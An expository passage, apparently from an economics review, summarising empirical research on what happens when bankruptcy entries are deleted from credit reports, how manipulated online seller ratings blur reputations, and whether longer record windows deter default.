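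Later researchers found similar effects. Gross, Notowidigdo and Wang (2020), in *The Marginal Propensity to Consume over the Business Cycle*, report that card limits rose by $778 and card balances by $290 in the year after a Chapter 7 bankruptcy disappeared from a person's record. The 2018 version of their paper covers more than 160,000 people whose bankruptcy entries disappeared between 2004 and 2011.

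Dobbie and colleagues compared people who had filed for Chapter 13 bankruptcy, whose entries disappeared after seven years, with Chapter 7 filers, whose entries remained for ten. Until the Chapter 13 entries disappeared, the two groups' credit had followed almost the same path. In a sample of about 300,000 people, deletion immediately raised credit scores by 9 points from an average of 594. Three years later, it had raised credit card limits by $1,328, or nearly half, and card balances by $781.

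These results do not fit the unravelling argument. Credit reports showed the date of each bankruptcy, so lenders could tell which ones were about to expire. If lenders had already stopped considering those bankruptcies, deleting them would have made no difference. Filers were never completely shut out of credit, though. Musto cites a 1993 study by Michael Staten in which 16% of filers had obtained new credit within a year of filing and 53% within five years.

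The likely explanation is that borrowers in the model differ only in their records, while real borrowers also differ in how risky they are. Dobbie and colleagues tested this by following people whose bankruptcies had recently been removed from their credit reports. These people were 5.2 percentage points more likely to fall behind on a credit card within three years than people who had the same earlier credit score but had never filed for bankruptcy. Among those who had never filed, 19.3% fell behind. For mortgages, the difference was 11.1 points, and the rate among those who had never filed was 11.7%.

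Lenders therefore have a reason to refuse people with old bankruptcies even when those people have as much to lose by defaulting as anyone else. In an extension of their model, Bhaskar and Thomas allow some borrowers to be more prone to accidental default. These borrowers are overrepresented among people with bad records, which makes lenders more willing to enforce the exclusion.

### Who gains and who pays

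Musto thought that deletion led lenders to give former bankrupts too much credit. In his data, their scores later fell below what their original scores had predicted, and they missed more payments. Dobbie and colleagues found no such harm over three years. They note that Gross and colleagues found none either, and suggest that Musto's result may be specific to his 1990s sample.

Borrowers with clean records can lose when bad entries disappear, because lenders can no longer tell them apart from former defaulters. *The Equilibrium Effect of Information in Consumer Credit Markets* examines what happened when US credit bureaus stopped reporting certain public records. For people whose entries were removed, card limits rose by 6%, and card debt rose by as much. Among people who had never had an entry, credit shifted away from those in parts of the market where such entries had been common. Total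 credit did not change significantly.

Deleting bankruptcy records may cause only a small overall loss. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's *Data and Welfare in Credit Markets*, it transfers about $19 million a year to former bankrupts through cheaper car loans and costs society as a whole about $598,000, or roughly $1 for every $32 transferred.

Employers also look at credit reports, but deletion did little to raise employment in the United States. Dobbie and colleagues used tax records for about 3.5 million people and could rule out an increase of more than 0.4 percentage points. Bos, Breza and Liberman (2016) studied a change in how long Swedish credit reports kept missed payments, and concluded that bad credit information reduces employment. In a later version of their study, as summarised by Dobbie and colleagues, deletion raised employment by about 3 percentage points. Far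 fewer people fall behind on their debts in Sweden than in the United States, so a bad entry may be more informative to employers there.

### Ratings of online sellers

Bankruptcies disappear from credit records on a fixed schedule, whatever the debtor does, but online sellers can influence what stays on their records, which makes their histories harder to interpret. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* cites a 2005 study by Livingston, who found that sales on eBay depended mostly on how many good reviews a seller had. It also cites a 2016 article in which Tadelis showed that sellers had significantly biased online ratings by bribing and harassing customers who left bad reviews.

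A seller who persuades a customer to withdraw a bad review looks the same as a seller who never received one. If a seller's sales fall after a visible bad review, buyers may be avoiding him because of the review. Or he may have let his service decline because he was planning to leave the site, which would cause both the bad review and the lost sales.

### Does the length of the window change behaviour?

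The bankruptcy studies show how lenders respond when they lose information. They provide much less evidence on whether keeping records for longer makes people more careful to repay, because everyone studied had already gone bankrupt. To measure deterrence, researchers would have to compare people who had not yet defaulted but who differed in how long they expected a bad entry to stay on their records.

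Comparing the two kinds of bankruptcy would not isolate the effect of how long a record lasts, although one stays on record three years longer than the other. Debtors choose between them, partly according to their income and assets, and the choice also determines how much they repay. Comparisons between countries have a similar problem, since a country that removes records sooner may also have different bankruptcy laws and attitudes to debt.

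Other laws affect how lenders treat people with old defaults. When Musto wrote, someone who had completed a Chapter 7 bankruptcy could not complete another for six years, which gave lenders some protection during that time. Bureaus also had to delete most other bad entries after seven years, so a former bankrupt's credit could improve while the bankruptcy was still visible. These deletions should have little effect on Dobbie and colleagues' comparison, because both groups lost their other bad entries at about the same time.

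Any extra deterrence from a longer window may also be too small to detect easily. Suppose lenders withhold the same amount of credit in every year that a bankruptcy is visible, and a debtor weighs each year at 90% of the year before. Extending the window from seven years to ten then makes the punishment seem about 25% heavier to him when he files. If he weighs each year at only 70% of the year before, it seems only 6% heavier. In either case, a debtor who files still faces three more years of reduced credit.
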